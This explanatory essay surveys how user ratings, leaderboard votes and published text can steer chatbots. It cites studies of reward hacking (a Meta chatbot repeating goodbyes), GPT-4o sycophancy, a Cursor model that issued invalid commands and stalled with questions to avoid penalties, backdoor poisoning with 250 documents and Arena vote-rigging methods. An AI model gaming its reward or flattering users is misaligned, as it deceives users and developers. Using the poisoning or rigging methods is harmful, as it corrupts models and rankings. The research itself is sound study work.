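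The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight overused affectionate sign-offs, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer did not intend.

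Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they expected it to improve only tone or style. They did not measure the chatbot's stances on contested issues. The hearts did reflect one preference beyond tone or style, since users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one. Removing such examples with a simple safety filter barely reduced the bias, so the team left the data largely unfiltered, including hostile examples, and relied on the separate safety reward.

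A coordinated group could have added hearts to a dataset like this one. If 1,000 people had given ten hearts each, their 10,000 hearts would equal a tenth of the 100,000 in the training set. But those 100,000 may have come from a much larger pool, whose size Han and colleagues do not give. If the chatbot had sent a billion messages in the period, users would have given about a million hearts. The group would then have given 1% of all hearts, and about 1,000 of its hearts would have reached the training set.

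Even 1,000 hearts could have a large effect on one topic. If one in a thousand of the million examples concerned immigration, and these drew hearts at the average rate, the group's hearts would outnumber the roughly 100 ordinary ones on that topic ten to one. However, about 900 answers without hearts would still count as negative examples. The group would also need answers supporting immigration to put hearts on. If its members got them by asking for an argument in favor of immigration, the reward model, which also takes the question as input, might learn only that people who request an argument like to receive one.

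Live tests may be easier to sway than training. Han and colleagues propose using the reward model's score, along with other checks, to decide whether a new version is fit for release, and they confirm the model's predictions with live tests. The second version's lead in its live test was about 97 hearts per million prompts, which ten people could supply with ten hearts each. Those people couldn't choose their version, but if they all preferred the same one, their hearts would favor it whenever they were assigned to it.

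On the four tests for steering, Meta's study gives unusually strong evidence of cause, because Meta assigned users at random to three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. The change reached everyone who used a given version, including people who never gave a heart. It fails the test of direction, because no group intended it and people who sent a heart to say goodbye presumably didn't mean to request more goodbyes. Han and colleagues do not report that Meta kept either version after the experiment, so the change's duration is unknown.

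### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

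OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

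OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company concludes only that each may have contributed once they were combined. Unlike Meta's study, neither account compares models trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

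The update had also generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing version, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's behavior specification discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the test users' positive reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

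The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the new reward trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that earned them through flattery would probably do well in both training and the test. User feedback therefore influenced the model's training and the decision to release the update.

The evidence that user feedback caused the change is weaker here than in Meta's case, but the change reached more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI released the update to everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new behavior lasted less than a week. No group had asked for it, and users' approval of individual answers together produced a model that many people disliked. Users later organized to keep GPT-4o available, but that campaign was about which models OpenAI offered, not the ratings.

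Sycophancy also differs from a change of stance. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with both supporters and opponents of immigration. If a researcher asked it neutrally worded questions, as Bhatia and colleagues did, its average stance might be unchanged. To detect sycophancy, the researcher would have to state an opinion first and see whether the answer followed it. A pro-immigration group whose members praised every answer that agreed with them could produce a sycophantic model by accident. The model would then express more support for immigration to the group's members and less to their opponents.

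### Coding assistants that learn from use

Chatbot companies usually collect feedback for a later update, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two of its models on users' behavior and released new versions several times a day.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how acceptance becomes a reward. In a simplified version, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

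$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

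Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for losses in quality before release. A cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

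Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

These systems change for all their users based on what users do, but the users don't coordinate and mostly want working code. A group with a different aim could try to exploit the same process. For example, programmers who wanted to promote a particular software library could accept only suggestions that used it. Faking behavior takes more effort than clicking a rating button, though, because they would have to reject useful code in their own work.

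The volume of data is also an obstacle. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If 1,000 programmers generated 1,000 requests each in a day, they would supply about 0.25% of the total, although their share could be much larger in the situations where the library was relevant. They could see within hours whether the model was changing. But other users would continue to train it, so any effect might fade soon after the group stopped. Nobody appears to have tested this.

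### Feedback loops between users and models

Repeatedly training models on their users could make small effects grow. A model influences what people think and ask, the next version learns from those people, and the cycle repeats. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) represents this as a sequence in which each prompt can depend on the model's last answer and each answer on the user's last prompt. The sequence can describe one conversation or a series of them. Under this framework, an A/B test compares conversations as well as answers, because users who receive different answers may then ask different questions.

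Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied whether such a loop could lock a whole population into one belief. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI combines the users' opinions and reports the result. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the users' increased confidence.

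With *N* − 1 users, the group becomes permanently fixed on a false value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where λ₁ is how much weight the AI system gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives to the AI system's. With 100 users, the threshold is crossed if both weights exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Large populations don't cross it automatically, because the weight on each person's opinion usually shrinks as the number of people grows. The theorem also concerns a question with a correct answer, unlike the question of how many immigrants to admit.

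The team then simulated 100 people and a central authority with the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from Reddit debates on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. They repeatedly consulted the authority, which had learned its views from them, and revised their opinions. On every topic, opinions moved to around either 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would mean that a coordinated group's early push might grow by itself. But the simulated people had no other source of information, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority. Since one model simulated both the people and the authority, its biases may also have shaped the outcome.

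Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

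Over the whole year, diversity in these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. New versions also differ from old ones in ways unrelated to user data. The study measured how varied users' writing was, not the model's values, so it can't show that users changed the model. It is relevant instead to whether models change their users, which is the other half of the loop.

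*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens to a model that keeps learning from user reactions. Small Qwen models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 experiments used simulated users and lasted from 14 days to a year. Some judges were separate small models that read the user's reaction without seeing the result.

One of these judges misclassified polite thanks as success. In three of its five runs on a simulated shopping site, the model's performance collapsed after the first night of training. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the best achievable performance for two weeks before their performance declined. In customer-service tasks, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge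 had classified those reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked.

The study looked at how well very small models succeed at practical tasks. It suggests that repeated training can do serious harm when approval is a poor guide to what the developer wants, as with the goodbyes at Meta. It also gives developers a reason to discard unclear or uninformed reactions. Doing so would make it harder for a group to steer a model by submitting many simple positive ratings.

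### Votes on public leaderboards

Users also influence developers through public rankings. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to turn votes into a score for each model. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

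Several teams have calculated how easily a group could rig this vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack in two steps. The attacker first works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for or against a chosen model whenever it appears. Simple programs that count the words in an answer could recognize a given model more than 95% of the time with well-chosen prompts. The researchers then simulated the attack on past votes:

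| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts the attacker must enter |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

An attacker who votes only when the favored model appears spends most of the effort waiting for it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use every vote instead. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting against the rival just above it, even when the favored model isn't in the comparison. In simulations with 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* simplifies the method to a rule that needs no calculation, in which the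 attacker votes for the favored model if it appears and otherwise for the worse answer.

Rankings based on honest votes can also be close enough for a few votes to matter. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing very few votes can change which models rank at the top, both on Arena and on similar sites for images, web design and search. Arena's operators worked with the first of these teams on defenses, including a login requirement and tests to exclude bots. At the time of that team's study, in January 2025, the operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

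A rigged vote changes a model's rank but not the model itself. It can affect the model only if developers respond to the votes, and there is good evidence that they do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena allowed some companies to test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

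To see how much this could help, they submitted two versions of one Cohere model that differed slightly in their strengths. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. On the scale that Min and colleagues describe, the probability that the first version beats the second is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1059-1097)/400}} \approx 0.55$$

A lead of ten places corresponds to winning 55% of direct comparisons. A bloc that cast a modest share of the votes could reverse such a result and change which version the company released. Chance alone could also reverse it, because each score was uncertain by roughly 20 to 30 points. For example, two identical copies of another model scored 1,069 and 1,052.

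Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a test made from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site.

Llama 4 is the clearest case of a model tailored to voters. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The entry ranked second, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell to fifth once the ranking corrected for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. Voters had influenced what Meta built, but they were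 partly rewarding presentation.

A leaderboard would give the immigration group an indirect and unreliable way to steer a model's values. Members could vote for whichever answer was more supportive of immigration, and a developer comparing private versions of a model might then choose the more supportive version. But the developer would see a single score that combined those votes with votes about code, poems and travel plans. The developer might also submit a special version for the ranking and serve a different one to ordinary users, as the Llama 4 case shows. The effect would then fail the test of reach.

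### Problems that only users notice

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that replacing user ratings with another AI model's judgments would lose information. A developer might prefer those judgments if ratings reward flattery and formatting. The researchers studied written feedback, such as a user's follow-up message that an answer is wrong. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the feedback, and a stronger model checked whether the fault was gone.

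| Answers and model | Fault fixed without feedback | Fault fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The team then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault and asked the stronger model which of the two answers was better. In real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when the larger model had written the answers, and 54% of the time when the smaller one had. In a further test on planted errors, a model was worse at judging answers to questions where it had needed feedback itself. A developer who relied on an AI judge could therefore conclude that user feedback was useless when it was correcting errors the judge had missed. The figures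 for real conversations are less certain because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether the fault was gone.

This gives companies a practical reason to keep learning from users despite what happened with GPT-4o. Written feedback could also suit a coordinated group better than a heart or a thumbs-down, because it can state what the answer should have been. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model keep only comments that should apply to every future user who asked the same question, and it discarded slightly more than half. In their example of a comment to discard, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. The model might well also discard a complaint that an answer should have argued for immigration, but it would probably keep a correction to the immigration figures in that answer.

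## Organized contribution of text

Ratings and follow-up comments let the immigration group react only to what a chatbot has already written. Its members could instead publish essays, forum posts or novels that make their whole argument, and hope that these influence a chatbot. They don't need an account with any AI company to do this.

Published text can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. If a developer trains on the text, the effect takes months to appear, and the answers usually don't link to the source. If the chatbot retrieves the page while answering, the effect can begin within days, and the answer often cites the page.

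A chatbot may repeat a published claim because it was trained on the text or because its search function retrieved it. Users may see the same sentence in both cases, and the popular term "LLM grooming", which means publishing text to influence language models, covers both. Researchers can tell them apart by switching off the chatbot's search function, or by training a model on the text and comparing it with one trained without it.

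### When 250 documents are enough

The obvious obstacle in pretraining is that anything the group writes will be a tiny fraction of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case where the fraction hardly matters. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus. Each document had a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

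This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about the length of a long blog post, and totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team got similar results when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also planted examples in fine-tuning data that trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Using a hundred times as much clean data barely changed how often the trigger worked.

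A handful of people could write 250 blog posts, but the immigration group can't expect its posts to work as documents containing a trigger do. Like the dash in the résumé experiment, the trigger has no competing text however large the corpus grows, while the group's posts would compete with ordinary writing about immigration, which increases with the size of the corpus. Producing nonsense or German in response to a trigger is also simpler than taking a new position across many differently worded questions. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more documents.

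They also did not test whether the behavior survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Hu, Hu and colleagues later found that a narrow triggered behavior can survive this training in models with up to 4 billion parameters that otherwise behaved normally (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026).

A trigger can be a dialect rather than an odd string of characters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports fine-tuning small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with examples that answered African American Vernacular English with toxic stereotypes. When about 1% of the examples were poisoned in this way, a 1-billion-parameter model gave markedly more toxic answers to that dialect, while its answers to standard English changed comparatively little.

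Millions of people could set off such a trigger without knowing it, so the change would reach many more users than one triggered by a secret phrase. But the dialect was probably rare in the instruction data, so the planted examples would have had little competition. The experiment also used fine-tuning data, which people who publish on the web don't supply directly.

### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

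The closest experiment to a campaign about values instead concerns how AI systems behave. Novels, news stories and research papers describe many machines that deceive people or resist being shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training models on such text makes them more likely to behave that way, and whether text about well-behaved AI has the opposite effect.

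To measure alignment, the study used 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation in which an AI system must choose between two actions. The aligned action is the one its developers would want, and the misaligned one would help the system gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, a system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current system's values.

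The team then had other language models write almost 15 million documents about AI systems in situations like these. Half showed the system choosing the aligned action and half the misaligned one, and both kinds gave the system's reasons. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. They covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents showing each choice per question. The other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, had no matching documents.

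Four models with 6.9 billion parameters each were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most of the material about AI removed. The third received ordinary text with about 1% good examples added, and the fourth received ordinary text with about 1% bad examples added. All four then had the same fine-tuning and preference optimization. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after this later training come from tests with a system prompt that calls the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

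| Pretraining text | Matched questions, before later training | Unmatched questions, before later training | Matched questions, after later training | Unmatched questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

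The good examples had a large and lasting effect. After later training, and without the system prompt, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action on 13% of matched questions, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI.

The bad examples had little effect by comparison, raising misaligned choices by six percentage points on matched questions and not at all on the others. After later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one that was not, so anyone who had published those documents to make AI systems worse would have achieved the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct later, but they did not test this.

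The timing of the added text mattered a great deal. When the team added good examples only during the last 50 billion tokens, roughly the last tenth of the total, the rate of misaligned choices on matched questions was 14% after later training and with the system prompt. This achieved about four fifths of the improvement from adding examples throughout, with a tenth of the added text. Putting the same amount into a short extra stage at the very end brought the rate to 9%, as good as adding examples throughout. Bad examples also did more harm when added late. The rate was then 42% to 43% even after later training, compared with 34% for ordinary text.

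The team's filter flagged 9.3% of the ordinary pretraining text, about 46 billion tokens, as related to AI or to villainous machines and similar characters. The 5 billion tokens of good examples were therefore far from a majority of the model's training text about AI. But the questions tested how an AI system handles a difficult choice, and much of the flagged text presumably had nothing to do with that, so the good examples may have been the majority of the relevant text.

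The researchers wrote those documents for the questions they would later ask, which made a good result more likely. The model probably did not just memorize answers, because it also improved on unmatched questions, from 40% to 6%. Still, both sets of questions came from the same field and covered similar risks. On a standard personality test, the pretrained models differed little in traits such as agreeableness and extraversion, and Tice and colleagues conclude that the effect on general personality may be fairly narrow. Similarly, essays in favor of admitting refugees might change a chatbot's answers on refugees and visas without making it more liberal in general.

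Other limits make it hard to apply the result to commercial chatbots. The models were small and chose between two written options instead of taking real actions. Each version was trained only once because of the cost. The models' later training was simpler than a large company's, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, so little of it directly targeted the behavior being tested. By contrast, a company that trains its chatbot to stay neutral on immigration would be training directly against the influence of the group's text.

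### How much writing that would take

The 5 billion tokens of good examples in general pretraining equal 50,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. If 10,000 volunteers shared the work equally, each would write 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words, which would take about a year at 1,000 words a day.

| Goal | Text needed | Novels of 100,000 tokens | Tokens from each of 10,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
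| Plant a rare trigger, as Souly and colleagues did | 420,000 tokens | 4 | 42 |
| Add good examples only late, as Tice and colleagues did | 500 million tokens | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Add good examples throughout general pretraining | 5 billion tokens | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Supply 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens | 1.5 million | 15 million |

The last row matters if the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus rather than the amount of text. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. Depending on the answer, the work would take 10,000 people either one year or thirty.

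A campaign on a single issue could also be smaller. The experiment needed so much text partly because it covered 2,671 situations, at about 2 million tokens each. To cover 50 questions about immigration as thoroughly, the group would need about 100 million tokens. If 10,000 volunteers shared the work, each would write 10,000 tokens, or a few long essays. However, their text would compete with far more existing text on the subject. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus concerns immigration, that is 15 billion tokens, 150 times as much as the group would write, and much of it already argues for or against the positions in question.

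Volunteers also can't choose the stage of training in which their text is used. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the late additions went into the stage where the developer adds selected, higher-quality text. An essay on a personal website is more likely to enter with the general web text, if the developer keeps it at all. The group's writing would have the most effect if it were accepted into a collection that developers value, but the collection's maintainers would then decide what goes in.

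### Novels about friendly machines

At least one group has tried to supply such text on purpose. In the funding proposal *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. That would leave 300 million words about well-behaved AI. Language models can write a novel for a few dollars, so he estimated that $7,000 would pay for enough new stories to double those 300 million words. At the same price, the 5 billion tokens in Tice and colleagues' experiment would cost roughly $90,000. Money and volunteers are therefore not the main constraint on volume, at least for people content to publish machine-written text.

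The project, called Hyperstition, is named after the idea that a story can help bring about what it describes. It received $5,000 from ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Siskind. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Siskind's announcement, in which he says he had doubted the theory in an earlier post. He had written there, as what he thought was a joke, that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about AI behaving well would solve the whole problem.

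Silverbook's first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, announced 5,000 novels. Most retell existing plots, such as *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, with a helpful AI companion added. Readers sent in about 200 plot suggestions, but most gave the models too little structure to write a whole book. The project then produced 40,000 short stories about invented beings who are always kind to humans, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The project planned to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, so that it would not see itself as one of the treacherous machines in older fiction.

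Tice and colleagues, who thank Hyperstition for its stories, tested two collections that fit these descriptions. One had 5,219 long works and 881 million tokens, and the other had 28,872 stories and 346 million tokens. They added each to the last part of pretraining, and the fiction did far worse than their own documents. The stories about invented beings did help somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was such a being.

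The comparison favors the researchers' documents, which they wrote to match the test questions. The researchers also point out that many of the words in fiction describe scenery, plot and other characters. Their documents were short and stated directly what an AI system did and why. Hyperstition's second report, *Special Persona Training*, describes the result as mildly positive but says its author is a bit more pessimistic about using fiction to shape a model's character. Dense, repetitive statements seemed to work better. According to the report, the stories were probably too repetitive for people to enjoy, yet training a model well would have taken far more repetition.

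A campaign that relies on the open web has a problem, because the text that teaches a model best seems to resemble spam, which developers try to remove. People who use software to feed junk pages to AI crawlers face the same obstacle. In the experiment, the researchers added the stories to the training data themselves, so the stories did not have to get past a commercial developer's filters. Their effect there came from training. Neither progress report describes any change in a commercial chatbot.

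### What models learned from state media

Governments have published far more coordinated text than any group of volunteers, and some of it has reached training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for long sequences of words that matched 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology.

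More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread across other websites, so a developer that blocked official outlets would still have collected most of them.

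The team next continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data, on 6,400 scripted articles. After a standard round of later training in English, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model rejected the claim and described the country as a people's democracy. Training on other Chinese news or general Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so, which shows that the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese.

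A volunteer group could write 6,400 articles, but it could not arrange for a company to run an extra stage of training on them. In this experiment, that stage contained only the scripted articles.

The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because outsiders can't alter their training data. Several commercial models, given the first half of a phrase typical of state media, completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that such phrases were in their training data. Waight and colleagues report on the paper's companion website that nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, answers in that language favored the government more where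 the press was less free.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these findings has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the full set. Together, the findings are the strongest evidence so far that organized text has changed the values of chatbots in public use. The change is in the direction the publishers would want and lasts as long as the model does. It affects people who ask in Chinese much more than those who ask in English, so it only partly passes the test of reach.

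Users would find it hard to imitate a government's influence on models. The researchers believe this influence has so far been an unintended by-product of decades of propaganda aimed at human readers. A government can order hundreds of newspapers to print the same article, and it can censor its critics, which reduces the amount of text that contradicts its own. The immigration group could try to get its articles reprinted as widely, but it can't remove anyone else's.

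Adding text from a community also doesn't guarantee that a model will take that community's side. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When questioned in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and a Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. Immigrants who only wrote more about their lives might make a chatbot better informed about immigrants without changing its position on border policy.

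### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to groom chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in a March 2025 report, part of which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites write little themselves and instead collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

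Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network publishes so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project warned that the sites' real audience might be chatbots. The group inferred this from the network's behavior, since nobody has published instructions from the people who run it.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. The figure became widely known, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 academic study, objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, chose obscure questions, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation.

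In the study's own test in April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

For the immigration group, the most important detail is which questions led to those citations. All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to ten of the 13 questions. Five of those ten came from NewsGuard, and the other five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about particular biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The remaining three questions concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and no answers to them cited the network.

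The study attributes this pattern to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If someone asks about such a topic, a chatbot's search may find only the propaganda. Under this explanation, Pravda pages reach users through search, and the network has not changed the models.

The evidence for retrieval is good, because the answers cited pages that the chatbots could find by searching. The evidence against deliberate manipulation, which the study's title presents as the alternative, is weaker. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a Pravda page but not why the page exists. A campaign could look for topics that nobody covers and publish on them deliberately, and the study notes that people can create such gaps artificially. The study is also preliminary, by its own account, and can't rule out that chatbots made up some of the false claims.

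Citations also tell us little about training. A model could learn a more pro-Russian view of the war from millions of Pravda network articles without ever citing one. To test this, researchers would have to look for the network's text in training data and train models with and without it, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media. The effect may also vary by developer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data.

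### What chatbots find when they search

Later audits give very different figures, mainly because they use different kinds of questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models, some generated from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When a question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

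In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk, tested models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI attributes this to retrieval, explaining that the models searched for the topic and, with no other coverage to draw on, used the sites they found.

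These two results are compatible. Thousands of news articles answer most people's questions about the war, so a propaganda page is rarely the best match, but it may be the only match on a subject that no newspaper has covered. The audits also counted somewhat different things, though that is unlikely to explain a gap between less than 10% and about 70%.

InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos asked five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organization founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. Of the 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or strengthened the claims, an intermediate rate, and 52% explicitly refuted them. A Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in cryptocurrency mining at state power plants. It cited the foundation's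 own article, so retrieval explains that answer.

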